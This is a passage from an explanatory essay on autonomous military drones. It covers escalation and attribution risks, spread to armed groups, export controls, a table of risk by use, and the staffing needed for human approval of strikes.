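These drones could make a wider war either less or more likely. No pilot dies when an uncrewed aircraft is shot down, so the country that owns it may find it easier not to retaliate. For the same reason, leaders may be more willing to send one. The war in Ukraine cannot show which effect is larger, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war when they introduced these drones.

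Speed is a second danger. Suppose two armies face each other across a ceasefire line, each with drones that automatically attack any launcher that fires. One drone mistakes a farmer's burning tractor for a launch and strikes it. The explosion triggers the other side's drones, and both armies lose people before either commander can intervene. If a person had to approve each strike, the first mistake could still happen, but someone would have to decide whether to respond. Waiting for approval would also give some launchers time to fire again, so the rule might suit a ceasefire but not open war.

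A government may also struggle to tell an accidental attack from an ordered one. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned what the drone had been trained to attack only because its computer was not encrypted. A government whose border post has burned down may have nothing to examine, and may not believe a neighbour who blames the software. An operator's log and a recorded approval would give the two governments something to discuss, though they would not prove good faith.

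### Spread to armed groups

The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states ban them, A News reports. The parts are cheap. The Jetson Orin, the small Nvidia computer found in the Zaporizhzhia drones, starts at $249. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but it is available through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). Hindustan Times reports that neither of the two main export-control agreements covers autonomy software for small drones. One of them, the Missile Technology Control Regime, applies its strictest limits to weapons that carry 500 kg over 300 km, so those limits do not apply to a drone carrying 3 kg.

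Autonomy might help an armed group more than it helps an army, because the group has fewer trained pilots and the automated features are quick to learn. But a group that can buy an ordinary FPV drone can already kill people with it, so autonomy adds the most danger in attacks that need many drones at once or have to get through jamming.

Sceptics of a ban can reasonably say that one army's restraint will not keep a $249 computer out of anyone's hands, but the trained recognition software is harder to make, and armies lose drones to the enemy every day. CSIS reports that opponents can copy Ukrainian hardware within weeks, but that encryption greatly slows copying of the software. Encryption therefore makes it harder for an armed group to reuse a captured drone, but it would also have stopped the investigators in Zaporizhzhia from finding out what the drone they examined was searching for.

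### Comparing uses by risk

The same software can be fairly safe in one job and reckless in another.

| Use | Likely result of a wrong choice | What a person adds | Risk if the drone chooses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Missed or false report | Context, before anyone acts on the report | Low, unless a strike follows automatically |
| Intercepting drones | Lost friendly drone; danger to crewed aircraft and people below | Knowledge of friendly flights | Low over empty country, higher near airfields and cities |
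| Striking vehicles | Dead civilians or friendly troops | Judgement about what the vehicle is being used for | Depends heavily on the place and the type of vehicle |
| Striking people | Death of a civilian, or of a soldier who has surrendered | Recognition of surrender, injury and civilian status | High almost everywhere |

A reconnaissance drone that picks where to look can do little direct harm. The danger is that someone will treat its report as a decision, as may have happened in Syria in 2019.

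Interceptors are the armed drones best suited to autonomy, because their targets have nobody on board. Shooting down the Switchblade was an expensive error, but it killed no one. Such an error is much worse when crewed aircraft share the sky, as the Patriot shootdowns show. Location also matters, because a falling drone or its debris can hit people on the ground. On 1 December 2026 a drone, or debris from one, crashed in front of a high-rise building in Kyiv, and residents reported seeing bodies nearby, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN* (2026).

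Attacks on vehicles vary most in risk, because few civilians drive tanks but many drive vans.

The mix of targets in Ukraine gives a rough idea of how much an army could automate at lower risk. Forsal.pl's *Z-bloger wypunktował dronową elitę Putina. "Musimy działać jak wróg"* reports Rubikon's own figures, which are probably inflated: 37 per cent of its hits were on drones and ground robots, 12 per cent on unarmoured vehicles, 9 per cent on armoured ones and 7 per cent on soldiers in the open. Ukraine attacks people far more often. Brovdi says his forces aim at least 30 per cent of their strikes at Russian personnel, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them*.

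Having a person check each of those strikes would take little labour. Brovdi's force flew 435,700 strike missions last autumn. If 30 per cent were against people, that is about 1,400 a day. At two minutes each, the checks would take 48 hours of work a day, which nine people could do in eight-hour shifts if they were busy 70 per cent of the time. Strikes come in bursts and in many places at once, so the force would need several times that many people, but they would still be a tiny part of Ukraine's drone programme. Jamming is the harder problem, because no one can check a strike by a drone that has lost its link. For attacks on people, the army then has to choose between losing the drone and letting it kill without a check.
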